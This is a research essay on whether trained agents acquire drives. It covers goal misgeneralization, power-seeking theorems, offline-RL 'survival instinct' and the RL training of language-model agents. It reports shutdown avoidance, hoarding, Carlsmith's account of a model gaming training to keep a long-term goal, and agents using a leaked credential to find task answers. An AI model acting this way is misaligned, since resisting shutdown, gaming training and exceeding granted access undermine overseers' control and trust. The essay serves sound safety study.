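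Steering also works on language models, as experiments with emotion vectors in Anthropic's model Claude illustrate. *ThinkEdit* (2025) found that adding a direction associated with long reasoning made every tested model reason for longer on school mathematics problems, while subtracting it made their reasoning shorter and less accurate. The direction can therefore control how much a model reasons, but the experiment did not test whether it tracks a shortage of anything, so the result doesn't establish that it is a need state.

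*Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to a need. An agent on a long job gradually fills its context window and may have to condense old material to make room. Later it may need some of the details it removed. Wang's team collected 72,912 decision points from long agent runs and had a language model label the ones where the agent needed to condense or recall something. They then fitted probes to the internal activity of the model Qwen3.5-9B just before the agent's next action. The table gives AUC scores.

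| What the predictor could use | Need to condense | Need to recall |
|---|---|---|
| Context length, number of turns and type of tool | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Words in the two latest exchanges | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Internal activity, given the task and the two latest exchanges | 0.776 | 0.761 |
| Internal activity, given the full context | 0.831 | 0.765 |

The recall result is more interesting because context length and the number of turns barely predict recall, so the probe was not just detecting that the job had run for a long time. For condensing, the probe's advantage over simple measurements is about 0.07, not much larger than the variation between data splits.

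Wang and colleagues describe their findings as predictive and do not claim to have found the cause of the model's behaviour. They did not change the activity to see whether the agent would condense or recall more often. The labels are another limitation, because "need" here means that another model judged the operation necessary. A model that follows the conversation well would contain much of the information behind that judgement, even if nothing in it pushed the agent to act. The study also did not compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, so it cannot show that this training produced the signal.

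The team also built a memory system that condenses old material when the probes detect a need. On 260 office, coding, web and security tasks, it cut one agent's token use by 73 per cent, while the average score fell only from 69.9 to 69.4. The system reads the signal from a separate copy of Qwen, while a different model does the task. The signal is evidently useful to an engineer, but this result doesn't show that the acting model uses anything like it.

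### A decisive experiment

A single experiment could hide a need from an agent, find the state that tracks it, alter that state and then make the resource worthless, but none of these experiments did all four.

The agent would be a recurrent network in a world like ForageWorld. It would receive a reward of 1 for each step it survived, so the reward would include no term for any need. As in Cho's experiment, the agent would see its food level only at the first step. Its memory, however, would consist of several hundred ordinary units, with none reserved for hunger. Meals would differ in size, and some activities would use up food faster than others, so hunger would not depend only on the time since the last meal.

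The experimenter would fit a probe for the food level and check that it predicted the level better than either the time since the last meal or the agent's recent inputs did. They would then edit a well-fed agent's activity once to represent a nearly empty store, and leave it alone, much as Chen switched off the light before giving the mice food. The agent gets no reading of its food level that could correct the false value, so if the network can sustain the state, the effect should last until the agent eats. If the state resembles hunger, the agent should also take more risks near predators and put off sleep. Random edits of the same size should not have these effects.

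Finally, the agent would train for some time on a task in which only reaching marked cells brought a reward and shortages did no harm. The experimenter would then clamp the hunger state at "empty" in some tests and at "full" in others, and count how often the agent went out of its way to eat. In further tests, the experimenter would block the agent's usual route to food.

| Explanation | Edit in the survival world | Detours to eat in the new task | Usual route blocked |
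|---|---|---|---|
| Unused record | No effect | No difference between "empty" and "full" | No difference between "empty" and "full" |
| Plan | Agent seeks food | Stop in both conditions | No detours |
| Habit | Little effect | Continue in both conditions | Agent repeats the old route or gives up |
| Drive | Agent seeks food and changes other behaviour | More when "empty" | Agent finds another route when "empty" |

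Real results would be less clear, partly because a drive and a habit can work together. Timing also matters, because every detour reduces the agent's reward in the new task, so enough training there would probably remove even a genuine drive. The experimenter should therefore measure how long the difference between "empty" and "full" lasts, and repeat the procedure with several separately trained agents, since Allchin's and Chaturvedi's results both varied between training runs.

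The same experiment would be harder with a language model. Hiding the budget counter would not be enough, because the model could recalculate how much it has spent from the text in its context window, so it would not need to keep a running record. Testing for such a record would require removing the earlier text as well, but unless the agent has some other memory, that text is the only place it could have stored the need.

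## How a useful subgoal can become wanted for its own sake

Some trained agents go on collecting a resource after it has stopped being useful. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that gather more keys than they can use, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that gather shields when nothing threatens them. Neither team rewarded its agents for keys or shields. This behaviour comes close to meeting the fourth criterion for a drive, but neither team looked for an internal state behind it.

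Both are cases of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what it was trained for. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random in the new setting does not qualify. Shah's team define the term by the agent's behavior and state that it does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or to have a "desire" to pursue it.

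### Keys and Chests

Langosco's agents moved through mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

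Suppose a training maze has 5 keys and 10 chests, and a test maze has 10 keys and 5 chests. Two rules for playing the game then compare as follows:

| Rule | Keys taken in training | Chests opened in training | Keys taken in test | Chests opened in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take only as many keys as there are chests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Take every key and open chests with them | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5, but later |

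The two rules produce the same behaviour in training, so the reward doesn't favour either one. An agent that only collected keys would earn nothing, so training taught these agents to open chests, but not when to stop collecting keys.

It could not have done so, because the training mazes never contained more keys than the agent could use. Each maze had 5 keys and 10 chests, and opening a chest used up one key, so there were always at least 5 more closed chests than keys in hand. In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, these agents spent their whole training below the setpoint.

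### How training strengthens a means

Langosco's agents learned by a method called PPO, which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. To judge this, a part of the network called the critic predicts future reward. After each step, the method computes

surprise = reward + γ × (prediction after the step) − (prediction before it)

Early in training, an agent often fails to reach a key. Suppose it reaches one, and the critic's prediction rises from 6 to 7 because chests usually follow keys. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco's team used, the surprise is 0 + 0.999 × 7 − 6, or about 0.99. Picking up the key brings no reward, but the surprise strengthens that action almost as much as a reward of one point would. This happens whether the agent took the key to open a chest or simply because it walks towards keys.

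Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn to pursue keys because keys provide more frequent feedback than chests. They connect this with the thirst penalty in the work of Singh and colleagues, where the reward itself came to include the means. In Langosco's experiment, the policy learned to pursue the means even though the reward was correct.

It is hard to tell what such an agent values, even in a simpler game. In CoinRun, the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When Langosco's team moved the coin, agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The critic's predictions were also much higher at the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on those predictions. But when the team made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's prediction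 was highest just before the wall. The critic and the policy had learned different substitutes for the coin. So even if a critic gave high values to surplus keys, which Langosco's team did not report testing, that would not show that the policy collects keys because of those values.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict which substitute an agent will learn after training on one goal object, or on two in succession. It models the agent's goals as a few hidden variables that change during training, an idea it takes from Rescorla's work on associative learning in animals.

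### "Reward is not the optimization target"

If a trained agent pursued reward itself, it should stop seeking keys once it could tell that they no longer led to reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should not expect agents to pursue reward itself. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these are usually about the task. If someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. It does not strengthen a plan to get the button pressed unless the robot was already acting on such a plan.

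Turner argues that selecting for agents that earn a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training levels, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue reproductive success itself.

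Turner says his argument mainly concerns methods like PPO, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world. He notes that some simpler algorithms provably converge on the policy that earns the most reward, but the proofs assume far more exploration than is possible in the real world. He also says he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model, which may already have learned about rewards.

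Turner's account fits the key-collecting agents well and explains how a tendency can persist after the reward that produced it stops. But it doesn't establish whether the tendency is a drive. Past reward could also produce a network that moves towards anything that looks like a key, and such a network would need no internal state that registers a shortage of keys.

### Longer episodes stopped the hoarding of shields

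Shah's team trained agents in Monster Gridworld, a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point if it runs into a monster without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent can hold up to ten shields, and it sees the whole grid and how many shields it has.

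The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none. Shah's team trained separate agents on episodes of 25, 100 and 200 steps, then tested them all on 200 steps. Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had stopped improving.

The agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so these agents had little experience of a world without them. In the longer tests, they often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields. They still collected some apples, and their behaviour fell between the best policy and always preferring shields. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about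 the rate of an agent moving at random, which suggests that they had stopped seeking shields.

This result goes against the simplest version of the idea that long-horizon training produces drives, because short episodes caused the hoarding and longer ones removed it. In a long episode, a resource has time to run low, but also time to become useless. The agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced both situations and learned to tell them apart.

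The important change was probably the variety of situations, not the number of steps. If new monsters had kept arriving, a 200-step episode would have been much like eight 25-step episodes, and shields would never have lost their value. Longer mazes would not have helped Langosco's agents either, as long as chests outnumbered keys. So we should expect the most hoarding from training in which a resource is always scarce, however long the episodes are.

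Goal misgeneralization does not always lead to hoarding. In another of Shah's worlds, agents learned to chop down trees faster than they grew back.

### Attraction to keys or a need for them

Neither experiment shows that an internal state caused the collecting. Langosco's networks had no memory and saw one image at a time. The image included the keys in the agent's inventory, so the network could in principle have computed how many more the agent needed, but it would have had to do so again at every step. The third criterion requires an internal state that outlasts the image, and these networks could not carry one from one step to the next.

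The game displays the inventory in the top right corner of the screen, and agents occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys shown there, which they already had. An agent that sought keys because it needed them should pursue them less when it has plenty, so this behavior suggests that the agents were responding to the sight of keys rather than to a need.

Every maze was different and the agent had to find a new route each time, so it was not simply repeating a fixed series of moves. But it could still have learned a general skill of moving towards keys, triggered by the sight of a key regardless of how many it held.

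Langosco's team measure whether behaviour is goal-directed by comparing how well two models explain an agent's path. In one model, the agent is trying to reach some goal, and in the other, it is a "device" that reacts to its observations by fixed rules. In a small grid world, paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location scored a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered. The team constructed these paths to check the measure and did not take them from trained agents. Because the measure uses only the path, it could not distinguish an agent that wants keys because it is short of them from one that always wants them.

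Monster Gridworld would allow a better test, because the agent receives its number of shields as a separate input. An experimenter could take an agent trained on 25 steps, remove all the monsters, and set that input to 0 in some episodes and 10 in others. If the agent collected shields equally often in both, a need for shields would probably not explain its behavior. If it collected more at 0, the experimenter could look for the internal activity that accounted for the difference and test whether changing that activity also affected how the agent moved around monsters. Shah's team reported averages over groups of agents, which do not show whether an agent with ten shields stopped looking for more.

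### Choosing levels that expose the mistake

If agents hoard keys because training never penalizes it, the obvious remedy is to include some levels where hoarding wastes time. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) examined how many such levels training needs and whether an algorithm can find them.

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and only 1 per cent of the levels distinguish the real goal from a substitute. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore produce this agent, which could then fail on nearly every level in a new setting. Abdel Sadek's team prove a general version of this result, which shows that the failure is possible but doesn't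 estimate how likely it is.

Their alternative uses regret, which is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent actually gets:

regret = best possible return − agent's return

An adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is large, and the agent trains on them. If the agent hoards keys, levels with surplus keys produce regret, so the adversary should keep choosing those levels until the hoarding stops. This approach is called minimax regret because the agent minimises the largest regret the adversary can find. The team prove that if an agent's largest regret is within 0.01 of the lowest achievable, its average return is also within 0.01 of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

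They tested this in their own version of Keys and Chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, but a small share had 10 keys and 3 chests, as did all the test levels. With ordinary training, agents collected too many keys unless levels with surplus keys made up at least about 10 per cent of the training levels. In CoinRun, Langosco's team had found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of levels greatly improved behaviour, so the share needed depends on the game.

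The best adversary worked at every non-zero share the team tested, down to 0.001 per cent. It could make altered copies of useful levels, and it was given the best possible return on each one by a separate program that had solved the maze. Designers would not usually have that information. When the same adversary had to estimate the best return from the highest score so far, it did worse on keys than ordinary training. With only 3 chests in the maze, agents rarely got a high score by chance, so the adversary's estimates of how much better they could have done were too low, and it failed to select the levels they most needed.

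These results show that a tendency to hoard can survive training in which several per cent of levels make hoarding wasteful, and that better training can prevent it. They don't show what the training removed, because Abdel Sadek's team measured returns without examining the networks' internal activity. The networks, like Langosco's, also had no memory.

### When the reward itself contains the means

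A means can also become an end because the reward function treats it as one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies reward functions learned from human choices. People often choose an option for what it leads to. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream to be healthy, but a reward function learned from that choice may reward eating vegetables for its own sake.

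A small error of this kind can be disastrous. Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state to the goal, and then returns to the common state. Suppose the wait averages 100 steps, the intermediate state costs 1 point and the goal earns 100. Each cycle then takes about 102 steps and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step.

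Now suppose the learned reward function gives the intermediate state 5 points because people are pleased to see the agent get there. Under this function, the full cycle earns about 1.03 points per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The best policy is then to stay there for ever and never reach the goal, which loses 1 point per step under the true reward. This can happen when the goal is hard to revisit and the means is easy to repeat. Marklund's team point to an agent trained with a learned reward on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

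They also describe how self-preservation could become an end in this way. If people want an agent to shut down, a learned reward function may reward steps towards shutting down. The agent could then get the most reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

In all these cases, the reward is flawed, so an agent that lingers on the ladder is doing what its training rewarded. It is closer to an agent with an unintended built-in drive than to one that learned a drive from a correct reward. Someone with access to the reward function could tell the two apart by checking whether it gives points for the means.

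### Theorems on power-seeking

Omohundro argued informally that almost any goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources and stay in operation. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

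V(s) is the best return the agent can get from s. R(s) is the reward for already being there, which the agent cannot affect. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. Unlike empowerment, power depends on how good the outcomes are as well as how many the agent can reach.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Power is 1/2 in a state the agent can never leave, since that is the average of one such number. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in either, power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With n choices, power is n/(n + 1), so ten choices give about 0.91.

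The main theorems concern what is best under "most" reward functions, meaning most of the ways to reassign any given function's rewards among the states. If shutting down is best under one assignment, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of another state where the agent could stay makes going there better than shutting down. So when the goal is to maximise average reward over an unlimited future, and shutdown is one of several states where the agent could end up, avoiding shutdown is best under most assignments. In *Pac-Man*, for instance, avoiding ghosts is best under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

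The result relies on strong assumptions: the world has finitely many states, the agent sees everything relevant, and its policy is optimal for its reward. It also counts every reassignment of rewards equally, although designers do not choose rewards at random. Turner's team only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxes the requirement of optimality and shows that similar tendencies arise in many decision procedures that can be redirected from one target to another.

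None of this implies that an agent values power for its own sake. An optimal agent rewarded for opening chests would leave surplus keys alone, because collecting them delays its reward. The theorems help explain why keys, money or continued operation are useful for so many purposes, and hence why training so often rewards agents for getting them, but not why an agent would keep pursuing them once they are useless.

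Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the argument by considering all the goals under which an agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. These goals can differ in what they reward in new situations, just as the two rules for collecting keys differ only when there is a surplus. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of these goals at random and then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or continue. If it can reach n states that it could return to repeatedly, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 per cent.

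The discount factor determines which states count. A state counts if the agent's discounted number of visits to it can exceed 1, because it is then worth more than a shutdown state with the same reward per visit. If the agent can stay in a state once it gets there, the state counts when it is at most 22 steps away at γ = 0.9, or 459 steps away at γ = 0.99. Giving more weight to distant rewards therefore strengthens the case for avoiding shutdown. In Monster Gridworld, however, longer episodes weakened the tendency to hoard. "Long horizon" refers to a higher discount factor in the first case and longer episodes in the second, and there is no reason to expect both to have the same effect.

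The weakest assumptions are that the agent has learned a goal and that every compatible goal is equally likely. CoinRun agents consistently learned to run to the right, which suggests that training strongly favours some compatible goals over others. The theorem also requires a new situation from which the agent cannot return to any state it saw in training. Even if all the assumptions hold, avoiding shutdown is still a means to whatever goal the agent has learned. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts some truth in the general claim but doubts how much it predicts, because in many situations an agent's options cannot be ranked by power in any useful sense. The paper argues that the claim is more informative about agents with a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

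### A "survival instinct" from cautious training

Self-preserving behaviour can also appear when the reward gives no reason for it. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. The team replaced the true rewards in the recordings with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. Agents trained on these wrong rewards often still hopped better and stayed upright for longer than the policy that had made the recordings.

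Li and colleagues trace this to two causes that work together. First, offline algorithms are usually pessimistic. They assume that anything outside the recordings may be bad, so they favour actions that keep the agent in familiar situations for a long time. Second, the data were biased. Recordings stopped when the robot fell, so the long ones mostly showed good hopping. An agent that tried to stay in situations like those recorded therefore had to stay upright.

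The effect depended on that bias. In a running task where every recording lasted 1,000 steps, agents trained with wrong rewards generally did no better than the recorded behaviour. They also generally did worse than agents trained with true rewards when the recordings came from a varied set of policies, because there were then many ways to stay within the data, some of them poor. The team trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms, and the more pessimistic algorithms tended to show the effect more strongly.

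The "survival instinct" that Li's team describe is a tendency to stay within the recorded data. An agent trained in the same way on recordings of robots lying still would probably lie still. The caution is part of the training algorithm, and the finished policy need not contain any measure of danger or any wish to continue. The team measured how well the agents performed and how long they stayed upright, but did not look for a state that tracked the risk of falling. So before we conclude that an agent avoids being switched off because it has a drive to survive, we need to know what data it learned from and how cautious its training was.

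## How training on language-model tasks differs from a survival environment

Most of the agents described so far learned in worlds where something could run out or pile up, such as food, keys or shields. Language-model agents mostly learn by programming, searching the web and doing office work. Their score depends on the result of the task, and usually not on any supply they have to maintain. If this training produces drives, it probably does so through a different mechanism from the one that might produce them in a foraging agent.

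### Outcome-based training step by step

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team on a family of open models, documents the training process in unusual detail. The largest model first trained on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, code, mathematics and other text. It predicted each next token, and training adjusted the network to make the right one more likely. It then trained on almost two trillion more tokens, including records of agents using tools. The K2 Team then used reinforcement learning to train separate copies for five kinds of work, such as search and tool use, and merged them into one model.

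The reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

1. The system gives the model a task and has it make several separate attempts. The K2 Team used between 8 and 128, depending on the kind of task.
2. In each attempt, the model writes out its reasoning and calls tools, and the tools or a simulated user reply.
3. When the attempt ends, a verifier gives it a single score. The verifier may be a set of software tests or another language model acting as a judge.
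4. Training compares the score with the average for the group, then makes every token the model wrote in that attempt more likely or less likely. It does not train on the text that came back from the tools.

In the version of step 4 that *GLM-5* (2026) uses for agents, the size of the push is simply

advantage = score − group average

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Every token in a successful attempt gets the same +0.75, including tokens in any mistaken steps. The K2 Team also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which changes the advantages to +1.73 and −0.58. If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero, so recipes such as *TRACE* (2026) discard the group.

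Suppose one successful attempt used 20,000 tokens and the other used 90,000. Both still get an advantage of +0.75. The advantage doesn't depend on how much of any resource the agent used or had left, unless the verifier's score takes that into account or a cutoff ends attempts that use too much.

Length can still have a small effect through the averaging. In K2-Horizon's training, each attempt has the same total weight, so each token in the shorter success is reinforced 4.5 times as strongly as a token in the longer one. But each token in a long failure is also penalized less than a token in a short one. Training therefore slightly favors short successes and long failures, which is not much like learning to save.

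### What a survival world has and these tasks lack

In ForageWorld, the agent's food level drops at every step, and eating restores it. In a typical programming task, only the space left in the context window reliably runs down, and the agent usually can't get it back, though some agents recover part of it by condensing old text.

A forager's needs also recur, so any part of its network that tracked hunger could be useful hundreds of times in an episode. A token limit matters once, near the end of an attempt, so a simple rule such as "wrap up when the conversation gets long" would be enough to deal with it.

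The environment resets after each task. The K2 Team's software tears it down, and in *TRACE* all the attempts in a group start from an identical state. The agent loses whatever it saved, so it is never rewarded for saving for the next task.

Running out of tokens is also much less serious than starving. A forager that starves loses all the reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode, while a language model that reaches its token limit typically scores about the same as if it had answered wrongly. The closest thing to death is probably a crash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes agents that deleted critical programs or even the whole file system during training. DeepSeek counts such a crash as a failed attempt, which gives the agent a reason to keep its environment working. The K2 Team's system, by contrast, destroyed environments that used too much memory or disk space, and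 its trainer drops any group that contains an infrastructure failure, so an agent that ran out of memory would learn nothing from it.

A survival environment rewards an agent for lasting longer, whereas training on language-model tasks rewards it for the finished result. Extra steps add nothing to the agent's score and may lower it, though the agent does have to keep running until the task is done. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports a hypothesis that rewarding models mainly for correct final answers also encourages self-preserving behaviour, because it teaches them to work around obstacles.

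Training on language-model tasks gives the first token of an attempt the same credit as the last, as if the discount factor were 1, whereas ForageWorld used 0.99. In principle, this favours saving early for a need that comes much later in the same attempt, but these tasks rarely include anything to save.

Finally, a forager's network starts with random weights, while a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing about hunger, debt and death. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a highly capable system with even ordinary human self-preservation instincts could be dangerous, and that a model might pick up human goals by imitating text. If it does, a drive could be easier to learn, since reinforcement learning would only have to strengthen a tendency the model already has.

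The K2 Team released copies of its models from every stage of training, so researchers could check whether a habit of saving was there before reinforcement learning. The comparison would be imperfect because the team used other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to generate training data, and some of those models had already undergone reinforcement learning. The K2 models could therefore have learned the habit by imitation before their own reinforcement learning began.

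### Context limits and time-outs

Limits do exist in this training, and some of them could teach an agent to save. The most common is the limit on context, which the K2 Team set between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Its effect depends on how the trainer scores an attempt that reaches it. Suppose that in a group of eight, two attempts finish correctly, five finish with wrong answers and one reaches the limit:

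| Treatment of the unfinished attempt | Its score | Group average | Push on its tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a wrong answer | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Counted in the average but not trained on | 0 | 0.25 | None |
| Penalised | −0.2 | 0.225 | −0.425 |
| Half credit if its work passes the tests | 0.5 | 0.3125 | +0.19 |

The K2 Team uses the second rule to avoid penalising the model for using up its budget. The third rule is based on *RISED* (2026), which limits episodes to 8,192 tokens and applies a penalty of 0.2 to unfinished ones. Under that rule, running out of tokens is almost twice as bad as being wrong. Even the K2 Team's rule can indirectly encourage the model to economise, because attempts that finish within the limit are more likely to succeed, and training reinforces whatever those attempts did, including any shortcuts that saved tokens.

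The half-credit rule comes from *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026). Under this rule, an unfinished attempt gets −0.44 if the other seven attempts all succeed and +0.44 if they all fail. The model therefore learns to avoid running out on tasks it can already do and to accept running out when nothing else works, which is sensible planning rather than a general aversion to low reserves.

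Time-outs work in much the same way. In their survey of long-horizon agents, Chen and colleagues say an episode can end in success, failure or a time-out. An agent that can't see a clock has to estimate the time left from what it has done so far. This is a little closer to the problem Cho's forager faced, except that a language model can reread its earlier text.

### Penalties for length

Some recipes make length part of the score. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* puts an effort number b, from 1 to 100, in the model's instructions and subtracts a penalty for reasoning tokens:

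penalty = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min)/τ) × (reasoning tokens / L), up to a cap

Here b_min is the lowest effort number used in training, L is a reference length, k₀ sets the size of the penalty, and τ sets how quickly the penalty shrinks as b rises. If τ is 25 and an attempt loses 0.2 points at effort 50, an attempt of the same length would lose about 0.07 at effort 75 and 0.03 at effort 100.

Training compares each attempt only with others at the same effort number. A model that always kept its reasoning short would do badly at high effort whenever longer reasoning solved more problems, so the easiest thing to learn is to follow the number. Like the longer episodes in Monster Gridworld, this training includes situations where saving helps and situations where it doesn't, so it should discourage the model from saving indiscriminately.

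Models might still respond to settings of this kind when the settings are absent. When the K2 Team used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to generate data, the models often referred to a "desired oververbosity" level that appeared nowhere in their instructions. In one snapshot of the team's synthetic data, 9.2 per cent of the examples did this. The K2 Team doesn't explain why, but the models may have learned from text written under such a setting. However, mentioning a setting doesn't show that a model economises because of it, and the team did not report whether these answers were shorter.

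A penalty can also teach an agent to give up. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a controller that guides a model's reasoning within a token budget. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, going over budget loses 0.3, and the controller is about to go over with a 20 per cent chance of solving the problem. Continuing earns 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.1 on average, and stopping without a solution earns 0, so it stops. To prevent this, the paper's reward also penalises wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused.

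### Tasks about money and access

Many training tasks involve money, but it usually doesn't belong to the agent. For example, DeepSeek's agents practise on imitations of business software, where an agent that processes a refund has no account of its own that might run out of money.

*RSIGym* (2026) comes closer to a survival environment. It gives a research agent a budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them. When the budget runs out, all paid work stops, including any training run in progress. If developers trained an agent on such tasks, it could learn to run cheap tests first and save money for the best candidate. But the budget only falls, and the agent has little need to track it internally because it can check its balance at any time.

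A simulated business would be the closest counterpart to foraging. The agent starts with some cash, spends it on stock and rent, and earns more from sales, so its balance falls and recovers many times. If the score is the final balance, money is the reward, and an agent that hoards it has a built-in drive. If the score is something else, such as the number of orders delivered, cash is only a means. The agent would then have reason to keep a reserve, like the gambler who wants to avoid ruin, and training could teach it to save even though nobody rewarded saving. The agent could still read its balance from the accounts, so a test for a learned drive would have to hide them.

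These tasks also reward access. The K2 Team accidentally gave its agents a GitHub credential that opened private repositories, where they could find solutions to their tasks. Outcome-based training reinforces such a discovery if the verifier accepts the answer, so an agent might learn to look for credentials in general. That would be more like the tendency to acquire resources that Omohundro described than like hunger, because access doesn't run low with use.

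### Goals that reach beyond the episode

An agent that deliberately saved for its next task would need a goal that extended past the current one. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines how such goals might arise, as part of the larger question of whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later.

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". One is whatever unit the designers have in mind, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user. The other, which he calls the incentivized episode, is the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. The two can differ, so even if designers call a chat an episode, training may still directly penalise a model for ignoring what happens after the chat ends.

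He illustrates this with an agent that each day can either take 1 point or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The designers call each day an episode. Carlsmith describes experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the probability of each action, learned to take the point. But some agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates how well each action tends to turn out, learned to give the points away almost 90 per cent of the time.

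Group-relative training should resemble the policy-gradient case if all the attempts in a group start from the same state. Suppose an agent leaves something behind that adds 0.1 to the score of each of the eight attempts at a later task. The group average also rises by 0.1, so each attempt's advantage stays the same. Training therefore doesn't reinforce leaving it behind, even if the environment isn't reset between tasks.

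Carlsmith's main reason to doubt that goals will extend past the incentivized episode is that no training update depends on what happens after the episode ends. Training also penalises such goals whenever they lead the model to give up reward now. For example, a model with five minutes to solve a mathematics problem might instead write a letter to the world about it, if that seemed more likely to get the problem solved eventually. It would then fail the task, and training would make that choice less likely.

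Long-term goals could still arise from training on short tasks, because goals don't come with time limits by default. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, and the two goals might earn the same reward in training. The agents that collected every key had a similar opportunity to learn the wrong rule. A model may also learn a limit measured in something other than time, such as 100 clicks, which don't take a fixed number of days. A model with a jumble of tendencies might also reflect on them later and settle on a long-term goal, as some people do. Carlsmith doubts that people are a good guide here, since many reflective people still choose short-term goals.

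Designers can try to train away long-term goals. For example, they can offer a coin-collecting model a choice between coins now and more coins later, and penalise it for waiting. Carlsmith thinks this is promising as long as the model doesn't understand that it is in training. Once it does, it might take the coins now to keep its long-term goal from being trained away.

A drive doesn't require a goal of this kind, as Dulberg's short-sighted agents showed. Similarly, a model that learned to save tokens within single tasks could keep doing so in later tasks without any concern for the future. Training would tend to remove this habit if it lowered scores, but finishing with tokens to spare often doesn't lower them.

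### Whether longer tasks make persistent motives more likely

Developers are training on longer and longer tasks. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained research agents with 128,000 tokens of context and more than 75 rounds of tool use. DeepSeek found that results on extremely long tasks kept improving as the context limit was raised to a million tokens.

Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make a model somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. A model trained on them gets more practice at predicting distant consequences and paying attention to them, and it could use those habits to pursue a long-term goal. He also suspects that a model trained to care about the next year is more likely to care about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes, but admits he can't justify this.

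I find his argument about incentives for developers more convincing.

A company that wants an agent to maximise next year's profit can't run thousands of year-long episodes, but it can reward actions that look likely to raise that profit. If its assessments are good enough, the highest-scoring policy may be to actually pursue next year's profit, a goal whose outcome training can't check. Because the assessments are predictions, they may also fail to distinguish the intended long-term goal from a similar but harmful one.

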